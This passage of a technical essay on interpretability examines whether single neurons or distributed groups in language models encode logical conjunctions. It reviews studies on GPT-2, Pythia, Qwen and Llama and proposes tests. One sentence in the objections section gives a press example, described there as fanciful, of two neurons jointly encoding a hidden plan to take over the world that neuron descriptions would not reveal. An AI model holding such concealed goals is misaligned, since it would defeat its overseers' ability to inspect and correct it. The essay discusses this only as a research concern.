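The remaining case concerns a rule about neurons rather than text. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026), Balogh examined the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens, looking for the neurons whose activity differs most between tokens that the layer treats almost linearly and tokens that it doesn't. Seven neurons are active on most tokens but tend to be silent on the latter kind. Neuron N2123 does the opposite. It is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, which Balogh calls "a hard IF/ELSE in the learned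 weights".

The percentage is one minus the IoU of the two neurons' active tokens. N2123 and one of the seven, N2, are both active on 18,259 tokens, and at least one of them is active on 429,427, so their exclusivity is 95.7%. But N2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and N2 on 78.3%, and two unrelated neurons with these rates would have an exclusivity of 89%. N2123 is active on about 5% of the tokens where N2 is active and about 35% of those where N2 is inactive. This is a strong association, but in an if/else rule the 35% would be close to 100%.

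Balogh's own control also shows that exclusivity is weak evidence here. In each of 1,000 trials, Balogh randomly drew seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active "exception" neuron, and 220 of these groups had higher exclusivity than the real group. The random exception neurons were active on 1–10% of tokens, slightly less often than N2123, and lower activity by itself raises exclusivity.

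The relation between N2123 and the whole group of seven is much more unusual:

| How many of the seven are active | Share of tokens | N2123 active | Rise in perplexity without the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 14.7% |
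| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

N2123's activity falls by 94.3 points from the first row to the last, while the largest fall in any random trial was 53.5. However, Balogh chose the real eight from 3,072 neurons for their opposite behaviour, and the random trials didn't repeat that selection. A fair control would search for the most opposed group in the same way. In an untrained copy of the model, the neurons with the same numbers showed no such relation.

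The rule "N2123 is active when all seven are silent" is a conjunction of seven conditions. If N2123 followed it strictly, it would be silent whenever any of the seven was active. In the table, N2123 is active on 83.6% of the tokens on which exactly one of the seven is active, and on more than half of those on which two are. Tokens on which all seven are silent account for only about a fifth of its activity. N2123 behaves much more like a neuron that counts how many of the seven are active, with a gradual threshold at around two or three.

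All eight neurons are in the same layer and receive the same vector at the same time, so none can respond to another's output. Even a perfect if/else relation between them would therefore not be a step in the model's computation. As Balogh recognises, their activations can be mutually exclusive only because their weights make them respond to different parts of the vector space. A rule about inputs would have to specify the property of the text that separates these parts.

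Setting N2123 to zero changed perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, by less than 0.1% at every level of agreement, and forcing it to be active when the seven agree had no measurable effect. These results show that the neuron does not act as a switch. The last column of the table, which comes from removing the entire layer, shows that the layer matters more on tokens where few of the seven are active. N2123 is a good indicator of those tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that it causes the difference. Balogh accepts this and describes the neuron as diagnostic, not causal.

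Redundancy could in principle hide N2123's role, and the April follow-up, *Darkness Visible*, makes it possible to check this. N2123 belongs to a group of five neurons, and when its activation is high, the other four are almost always active too. Zeroing all five raised perplexity by only 0.2% on average. Perplexity rose by 2.4% on tokens where few of the seven are active and fell by 0.4% where most are. The group therefore has a small effect of the expected kind, though far smaller than that of the whole layer. Zeroing 20 neurons connected with the exception pattern raised perplexity by 2.1%.

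Both branches also push the model towards the same common words, whereas an if/else rule would be expected to produce different outputs from each. *Darkness Visible* reports that N2123's output weights point in nearly the same direction as the average of the seven, with a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

The follow-up also examines what kind of text activates N2123. The neuron tends to be active on word fragments, and whole content words inhibit it. One test used 15 matched pairs of sentences, such as "After the dog struggled the vet took off the muzzle" and the same sentence with "scratched" instead of "struggled". Readers can mistake "the vet" for the object of "scratched". N2123's average activation at the word that resolves the ambiguity was 0.102 in one version and 0.105 in the other. With 15 pairs, the test could reliably detect only a large difference,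 so it rules out only a strong response to this kind of ambiguity. No matched-pair test has yet confirmed what the neuron responds to.

The two papers also disagree about how often N2123 is active. In the March paper, its activation exceeds 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and 1.0 on 6.2%. In *Darkness Visible*, the figures are 70.9% and 11.3%. That paper ignores the sign of the activation at the lower threshold, so it counts some of GELU's small negative values as activity. This may explain part of the gap at 0.1 but not the gap at 1.0. The difference is unresolved, and "N2123 is active" refers to different sets of tokens in the two papers.

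It is unknown whether larger models have anything similar. Balogh looked at neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large and found no comparable pattern, but neurons with the same number in different models are unrelated. *Darkness Visible* predicts that an equivalent group will appear in the last layer of deeper models. Testing this would require a new search in each model and a control that repeats the search on random weights.

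## Conjunctions computed by many neurons together

A layer can compute A AND B even if none of its neurons is specific to that pair. Later layers take weighted sums of the layer's activations. If one such sum is close to 1 when both conditions hold and close to 0 otherwise, later layers can use the conjunction, whatever the individual neurons respond to.

### How many neurons the pairs need

With one neuron per pair, m conditions need m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which gives the 499,500 mentioned earlier for 1,000 conditions. Hänni and colleagues show that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough for networks that compute many layers of logic in sequence, if only a few conditions are true at once. That would be 100 neurons for 1,000 conditions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For other tasks, their theorems give about √m neurons when the inputs are themselves in superposition, and a power of log m when each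 condition has its own input.

The logarithmic factors are large. In the simplest case, the proof uses about log⁸ m neurons for m conditions, divided by the square of the permitted error. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million conditions, compared with 500 billion neurons if each pair had its own. For 1,000 conditions it is about 97 million, far more than the number of pairs. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving only for very large m, although smaller networks can also save neurons.

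### The construction

The neurons are counters of the kind described earlier. Each reads a random subset of the conditions, with a weight of 1 on each condition and a bias of −1. A later layer recovers A AND B by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both A and B. If both hold, every neuron in that group outputs at least 1. If only A holds, a neuron in the group responds only if its subset contains another true condition. This is rare when few conditions are true, so the average stays near 0.

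A small version, with subsets chosen by hand instead of at random, has 8 conditions and 14 neurons for the 28 pairs. The neurons read these subsets: 1238, 1247, 1256, 1346, 1357, 1458, 1678, 2345, 2367, 2468, 2578, 3478, 3568 and 4567. Every pair of conditions occurs in exactly three subsets. The readout for "1 AND 2" averages the first three neurons:

| Conditions that are true | Neuron 1238 | Neuron 1247 | Neuron 1256 | Average |
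|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If at most two conditions are true, a cut-off of 0.5 gives the right answer for every pair. With three true conditions, false readings can reach 0.67, so the cut-off must be higher. With four, such as 1, 3, 4 and 5, the reading for "1 AND 2" is 1 even though 2 is false, so no cut-off works. Whatever its size, the scheme works only when few enough conditions are true at once.

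### One of these neurons in a four-cell test

Suppose a tester examines neuron 1238 for conditions 1 and 2, using sentences in which conditions 3 and 8 are false. The neuron's mean activation is 1 when both conditions are true and 0 otherwise, which is a perfect AND. Its pre-activation is 1 when both are true, 0 when only one is true and −1 when neither is true. These values have no interaction, so the neuron computes the AND itself. But it would pass the same test for the other five pairs of conditions 1, 2, 3 and 8, so the accurate description is "at least two of these four conditions", which is an OR of six ANDs.

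This mistake is easy to make with matched sentences because they hold everything else fixed. Varying the other conditions may not reveal the mistake either. If conditions 3 and 8 are each true in a tenth of the inputs, independently of everything else, the four means become 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.01. The single-condition means are 17% of the full response, within the 20% margin suggested earlier. The first neuron of the running example could be of this kind.

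Testing the neuron on natural text would show that it also responds to other pairs. If the six pairs are equally common, only about a sixth of its responses would come from the pair under test. A neuron that takes 50 conditions as input would respond to 1,225 pairs, and each pair would account for a tiny part of what activates it.

### What the theory assumes

The proofs assume that each condition is either true or false, that few are true at once, and that the readout is chosen with full knowledge of the weights. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In deep networks, small errors would accumulate from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them. They cite weak evidence of such correction in GPT-2 small, where slight changes to an activation vector barely affect the output. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions similar,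 newer evidence from large language models. Error correction would be useful for many other reasons, so neither result shows that these models share neurons among conjunctions.

Hänni and colleagues prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a wide enough layer with random weights. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on A and B have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. When both conditions hold, two weights of the same sign move the pre-activation further from its usual value than two opposite ones do, so the same-sign neurons have a higher average output after the ReLU. When either condition is false, the two groups have equal averages and cancel. A tester can therefore find a good readout for A AND B in a layer that never learned the conjunction, and later layers may not use that readout.

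### Small networks that learned to share neurons

Training does produce neurons shared between conjunctions in small networks. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to compute an OR of eight ANDs, each over a different pair of inputs. They define a pair's code as the set of neurons with positive weights on both inputs. The code for x₃ AND x₁₁ had six neurons. The code for x₉ AND x₁₃ had four, two of which were also in the first code.

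Neuron 4 belonged to four codes. It also responded to x₃ together with x₄, which come from different pairs, so its activation alone couldn't establish that any of the eight ANDs was true. The network still got this case right because x₃ and x₄ shared only two of the neurons that counted in favour of a "true" answer, and another neuron counted strongly against that answer. One neuron per pair would have used only half the layer, so lack of space doesn't explain the sharing. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than separate ones, but they have not tested this.

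They also trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on ANDs of four inputs. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. By then, the average AND had only about two neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs. According to the theory, sharing neurons lets a network compute more conjunctions than it has neurons. These networks shared neurons but did not achieve that saving.

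Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, did obtain that saving, by training networks on the task of Hänni and colleagues. The standard network had 100 conditions, three of them true at a time, and 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. But its solution was not theirs. Every neuron read every condition, with one of two weights: typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the conditions and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair A and B, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other condition true, their activations are:

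| Input | Both weights positive | Only A's positive | Only B's positive | Both negative | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| b₃ | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 1 |

The readout adds the first and fourth classes, subtracts the second and third, and multiplies the result by 4. This computes A AND B exactly, but no class of neuron would pass a four-cell test. The neurons that respond most when both conditions hold only add the two conditions. The interaction comes from neurons that are more active when a condition is missing. Someone who tested this layer one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that it doesn't compute A AND B.

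Other true conditions add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. Newgas argues that spreading each AND over the whole layer gives smaller errors than the sparse construction when few conditions are true, though the argument relies on approximations. The networks didn't give each pair its own neuron, even when they had enough neurons to do so. When ten or more conditions were true at once, some of the smaller networks learned to output roughly 0.4 × (A + B) instead of a conjunction.

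Whether a network shares its neurons between functions can also depend on how training penalises errors. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a network with 50 neurons that had to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. These are functions of one input, not conjunctions, but here too the network has fewer neurons than functions to compute. When trained with the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the rest. It computed all 100 approximately when trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more. It then used 5 to 7 neurons for each input, and each neuron was used for 10 to 12 inputs.

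They tested the codes by moving one input's activations onto the neurons of another input's code. For every pair of codes of equal length, the largest output was then the one for the second input. This test is useful because, as Shi and colleagues recount, an earlier version of this network seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons until others traced its advantage to an unintended linear term in the task.

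In *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, Barzilai (2026) studies a two-layer network that learns an OR of ANDs, each over its own block of inputs. After one training step, some neurons count how many conditions in a certain set are true. If the set contained exactly the conditions that violate the conjunction, ReLU(1 − count) would compute the AND, because the conjunction holds when the count is zero. But the set also contains irrelevant conditions, so the count can be high even when the conjunction holds. Barzilai proves that a weighted sum of many such neurons, with different biases and slightly different weights, can still approximate the conjunction, and that training the output layer finds such a sum.

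This result holds for every distribution of inputs, but only for a special training procedure that adds noise to the biases in its first step. The proof needs an enormous number of neurons because useful counters are so rare. It shows that gradient training can in principle build conjunctions out of counters, but doesn't establish whether ordinary training does.

### First names and surnames in Pythia

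*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to trace a shared conjunction in a language model. This Google DeepMind study examined how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Nanda and colleagues narrowed the lookup down to MLP layers 2 to 6. The input to these layers is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, and the output indicates the sport. This reduced model was right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

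The team first tested what it calls single-step detokenization. On this hypothesis, many neurons work in parallel, each computes an AND of the two names with its own GELU, and its output supplies everything the model knows about the athlete. Three predictions failed:

- The five layers should not depend on one another. But when the team replaced what one MLP layer passes to another with an average, performance fell significantly, especially for signals from layer 2.
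- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team ablated each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, apart from two facts that are both years.
- The neurons that directly affect the answer should create the interaction between the names. As described earlier, most of it was already present in their inputs.

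The team's other hypothesis, hash and lookup, is that early layers turn each full name into a vector nearly unrelated to the vectors for similar names, much as a hash function scrambles its input. Later neurons then respond to these vectors. This would explain how a neuron can respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan but not to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

To test for scrambling, the team applied the difference of differences to whole vectors. If a layer f only adds up contributions from the two names, then

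f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

The outputs of most of the MLP layers were 60–70% of the way to breaking this equality completely. But the team expects that a layer with random weights would also scramble names fairly well, so the result is only weak evidence of what the model learned.

The strict form of the hypothesis, in which the early layers only scramble names, failed too. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the sport rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a clear jump between layers 4 and 5, and known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones. If the early layers only scrambled names, their output would contain no readable information about the sport, and they would treat famous and invented names alike. The evidence fits a mixture, in which early layers scramble names but also begin to identify the sport, but that version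 is very hard to refute. Google DeepMind's team considers its attempt to explain the mechanism mostly a failure.

The baseball neuron in layer 5 is a partial exception to this pattern of computation spread across many neurons. It separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does more than amplify an existing signal for baseball, since the AUC fell only to 0.83 when the team removed the relevant directions from the neuron's input weights. But the neuron detects a property that many athletes share, not one combination of names, and it also responds to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

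Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) later found more localised results in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or organisation. They ranked the model's neurons for each of 200 well-known entities. For 99% of the entities, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers. For 131 of the 200, suppressing that neuron damaged recall about the entity without destabilising the model.

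Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 reduced a recall score for Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. This intervention is stronger than an ordinary ablation because it inserts a large opposite signal, so the result doesn't show how much recall the model would lose if the neuron were silenced.

The reverse test is more persuasive. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average vector for an entity, and switched on one entity's neurons. On 109 questions the model could already answer, the right answer was among its five most likely next words 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they switched on neurons for the wrong entity. One neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several raised that only to 42. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which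 may inflate these results.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Nanda and colleagues studied 1,500 athletes in an older, smaller model, while Yona and colleagues chose very popular entities and found weaker effects in the six other models they tested. A famous name may have its own neuron even if thousands of other names share neurons. An entity cell also doesn't necessarily compute a conjunction of names. Yona and colleagues searched for these cells by comparing prompts about one entity with generic prompts, not with near misses such as "Michelle Obama", and the same neuron often responded to misspellings of the name. The neuron may receive an identity that earlier components have already put together.

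### Testing for a shared conjunction

The tester can check whether one neuron or many encode a conjunction by comparing the best single neuron with a linear readout from k neurons, for k = 2, 5, 10 and so on. The scores should come from held-out data that includes near misses and ordinary text. If adding neurons doesn't improve the score, a single neuron encodes the conjunction. If the score keeps rising over dozens of neurons, the conjunction is probably distributed across them.

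In the network with 14 neurons, when exactly two conditions are true, the largest false reading for "1 AND 2" is 1 using one neuron, 0.5 using two, and 0.33 using three. If all 28 pairs are equally common, conditions 1 and 2 are the true pair only one time in six when neuron 1238 responds.

Such a readout needs three comparisons, because a flexible readout can succeed without a learned conjunction:

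- **A sum of A and B.** As noted earlier, a sum can fit a perfect AND fairly well on a balanced test set. The readout has to do clearly better, and its four means should be close to 1, 0, 0 and 0.
- **The layer's input.** If a readout from the vector that enters the layer works equally well, an earlier layer computed the conjunction.
- **A layer with random weights.** Given the theorem on random layers, the trained layer should need fewer neurons or make smaller errors than a random layer of the same width.

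The model may never use a readout, even one that passes all three, so the tester also has to ablate the neurons as a group. In the small network, removing one of the three neurons for "1 AND 2" lowers the reading from 1 to 0.67, which is still above every false reading when only two conditions are true. Removing all three lowers it to 0. But each of those neurons also helps compute five other pairs, so the readings for 15 other pairs fall to 0.67, and those for the remaining 12 don't change. If the code is shared, ablating the group should therefore severely damage one conjunction and mildly damage many others. Ablating a control group of equally active neurons that have no pair in common should cause only the mild damage.

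The measure has to detect partial damage. When the DeepMind team cut the connections between MLP layers, the loss changed much more than the accuracy, because an answer changes only when the damage crosses a threshold. The tester should also run the reverse test on all k neurons at once, because copying the activation of only one may have no effect, even if the model relies on the group.

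## How many neurons have one describable job

The conjunctions described so far come from small networks, a board game and a few selected neurons in language models. How often single neurons in a large language model encode conjunctions depends partly on how many of them have one describable job. Estimates of that share published since 2023 range from 1.7% to about 90%, largely because the researchers counted different things, and none counted conjunctions.

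### Descriptions that predict activations

The lowest estimate comes from a 2023 OpenAI project on GPT-2 XL by Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues. Of the model's 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) had a GPT-4 description that predicted their activations well enough to pass the team's cut-off.

This is a count of successful descriptions. A neuron with a single job could score low because GPT-4 described it badly, or because the description was right but didn't specify how strongly the neuron responds to each word. A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate either, as Huang and colleagues' tests showed.

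Shone and Dunlap (2026) recount in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that poor scores were one reason researchers moved away from neurons. Another was that some neurons seemed to have no theme. A paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

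### Two hundred neurons for one task

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares the two approaches by counting how many neurons, or how many autoencoder features, are needed to reproduce subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The inputs come in pairs such as "The parents", which takes "are", and "The parent", which takes "is". The measure m is the difference between the logits of the two verbs.

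The researchers used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributes to m. On 40 new pairs, they kept the neurons with the highest estimates, set all the others to their means, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) ÷ (m in the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, and a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both. A circuit of autoencoder features needs roughly the same number of units. Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because the comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector instead of neurons, which makes the circuits about 100 times larger. A better method of estimating contributions closed the remaining gap.

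A small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it has one job, because the same neurons may do something else on other text. The paper also acknowledges that its circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Its second experiment is closer to a test for a conjunction. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to combine "the answer is a capital" with "the state is Texas". The researchers chose 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from a circuit of 257, sorted them into six groups and multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions. Each intervention removed one condition, and the model gave an answer that fit the other.

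This shows that the output depends on both signals but not that any one neuron combines them. The obvious candidates are the three neurons in the "say Austin" group, although one is described as "words ending in 'un'". A tester could suppress the Texas and capital groups one at a time and check whether these neurons stop activating in both cases.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

The highest estimate comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the AI company Goodfire published on 15 October 2026. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about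 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary and says that the result depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Whether that counts as one job is a matter of judgement. In smaller sets that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

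The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that has learned one thing starts responding to related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This neuron follows an OR of related rules, so a neuron with "one main job" can still respond to more than one condition.

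If this is right, unrelated conjunctions should rarely share a neuron, contrary to what superposition predicts for a network with too few neurons. Cammarata tested this on InceptionV1, the image classifier with the best-known polysemantic neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence about one family of image networks. But the small networks described earlier did learn to share neurons between unrelated pairs of inputs, and it is still unclear how common such sharing is in large models.

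### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. On the new reading, it detects a pointed V shape, which both have in common. Press reports on the essay happen to give examples for all four cases of a test, if A is "the image contains a V shape" and B is "it shows an animal's face or the front of a car":

| Case | Examples | Response |
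|---|---|---|
| A and B | Cat and fox faces, cars seen at an angle | Active |
| A only | Corner of a pool table, V-shaped flames | Active |
| B only | A dobermann's face | Not active |
| Neither | A snail's shell | Not active |

The dobermann and the snail are in Hindustan Times, the flames in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and the car's angle in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. These examples fit a neuron that needs only the V shape, but they are a few striking images, and calling the neuron "active" doesn't show whether it responds more strongly to a cat's face than to a pool table with the same outline. If it does, the subject of the picture contributes too. According to Head Topics, a revision of the essay on 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their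 common feature. Testing images with matched outlines would show how much the outline and the subject each contribute.

### The technical paper

Cammarata's colleagues published their own measurements on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

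For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This test for "one job" is stricter than finding a common theme among a neuron's top activations, because it considers how the network uses the neuron. They also state that some neurons are polysemantic.

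They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in three ways. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Finally, the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

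Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. That figure doesn't cover a neuron contributing one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output has one meaning even though its inputs look unrelated. Its input rule is probably an OR of two or more conjunctions, which can't be inferred from the word "John" alone.

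### Why 1.7% and 70% are not comparable

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project | Neurons with a description that predicts activations well enough | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, GPT-2 XL | Sampled neurons judged to have one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, Qwen3-32B | Poles judged to have one main job | about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases with two unrelated concepts in the output | about 1% or fewer |

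The first two rows concern the same model, so better architecture can't explain the difference. Chance can't explain it either, since the sampling error for 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points. The criterion and the tools both changed. In 2023, GPT-4's predictions had to correlate with the real activations. In 2026, a researcher with much better AI tools judged whether the neuron had one main meaning. A neuron whose theme is obvious but whose activation strength varies for unknown reasons could pass the 2026 test and fail the 2023 one.

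About 350 of the 500 neurons passed in 2026, whereas only 8 or 9 would pass at the 2023 rate. Scoring the new descriptions of those 350 neurons by the old method would separate the two causes. If most passed, better descriptions would explain the gap, and if few passed, the looser criterion would. Until someone runs this test, there is no reason to call the change a fortyfold improvement. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi also denies that the 1.7% and 90% figures are directly comparable, but calls the work an important update.

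The 90% figure counts poles rather than neurons. GPT-2 XL's neurons effectively have one pole each, but a gated neuron has two. If 90% of poles had one job, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one job in 81% of gated neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, like the one described earlier that responds positively to "it" and negatively to Russian nouns. In one layer of OthelloGPT, 913 of 2,048 neurons closely follow an explicit logical rule, which is a more specific claim than any in the table.

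### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He objects that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata argues that a neuron with two or three meanings is best treated as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network presumably represents them similarly, and that why they share a neuron matters more than how many there are.

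One of Cammarata's examples, which thezvi quotes, shows why it is hard to tell by inspection whether a neuron has one describable job. The neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali and on strings of Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. This looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the strings and found "pr" words. Looking harder can therefore uncover a real pattern, but it can also turn up a chance one, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. It would be easy to test this neuron by encoding words with and without "pr" in Base64 and comparing its activations.

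Nanda also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being sure of the rest. Hindustan Times gives a fanciful example, in which a neuron for pointed objects is part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A later component would compute this dangerous conjunction, so accurate descriptions of the two neurons would not reveal it. Nanda therefore argues that researchers must also explain how neurons connect. Tigges and colleagues' modes are a step toward such an explanation, because they depend on a neuron's connections.

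*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that the sparsity result comes from a single model. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had one job, there could still be far too many for anyone to follow on a single token. The original test on Goodfire's model left untouched the expert that processes every token. When the ranking includes that expert, the share is 12%.

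In two mixture-of-experts models, the same study found that expert neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. A neuron that responds to every token it receives would look like a detector for whatever the router sends it. A neuron could also seem to encode a conjunction when it supplies only one condition and the router supplies the other. A tester could separate the router's contribution from the neuron's by running the expert on tokens that the router would normally send elsewhere. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this also happens in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

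Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the findings depend on which prompts researchers test. Interpretability is meant partly to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and a neuron with one job on ordinary text may have a different job in those situations.

### One theme, several possible rules

In the running example, the first neuron responds only when the word "cell" and the topic of prison occur together, while the second adds separate responses to each. An auditor could describe both as "prison cells" and count each as having one job. A neuron that responds to the word "jail" in any context also has one job, but it encodes no conjunction. The share of neurons with one job is therefore not an estimate of the share that encode conjunctions.

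How the auditor selects the activations to read makes a large difference. Cammarata mentions two options, a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest. Suppose again that a million words contain 20 uses of "cell" in prison passages, 180 uses elsewhere and 4,980 other words in prison passages, each with the mean activation of its kind:

| Words the auditor reads | First neuron | Second neuron |
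|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | "cell" in prison passages | The same |
| Top 200 | All uses of "cell" | The same |
| Top 5,180 | All uses of "cell" and all words in prison passages | The same |
| Above half the highest activation | "cell" in prison passages | All uses of "cell" |
| Above a quarter of it | "cell" in prison passages | All uses of "cell" and all words in prison passages |

Both neurons rank the words in the same order, so selecting words by percentile gives the auditor identical lists. A cut-off at a fraction of the highest activation distinguishes the two neurons. Tigges and colleagues define strong activations by percentile (above the 97th or below the 3rd), but their replacement test also uses the predicted strength of each activation, so it could reveal the difference.

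A narrow job may itself be a conjunction. In another passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks the feeling of being proved right when a cheap purchase outperforms an expensive one. Taken literally, this requires that the purchase was cheap, that it worked better than a more expensive one, and that the writer feels vindicated. A test would need one kind of text that meets all three conditions and three kinds that each lack a different one, such as a neutral product review in which the cheap kettle wins. The neuron might respond to vindication of any kind. If larger models do have narrower neurons, as Cammarata reports, more of the neurons' descriptions will contain several conditions that need this kind of test.

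None of these counts comes from testing neurons on matched negatives. OpenAI's project used top-activating and random excerpts, and the 70% and 90% figures are judgements about how many jobs a neuron has. The agreement task uses matched sentences, but to score whole circuits rather than to check what single neurons respond to.

Tigges and colleagues measured their 95% accuracy against random text, which contains few near misses. The description "passages about prisons" would therefore score almost perfectly for a neuron that fires only on the word "cell" in those passages.

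An audit of conjunctions could start from the same random samples. The auditor would select neurons whose descriptions contain two or more conditions, write near misses for each condition, and report how many neurons stay close to their baseline on all of them. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure, and that study would be a good place to include near misses.
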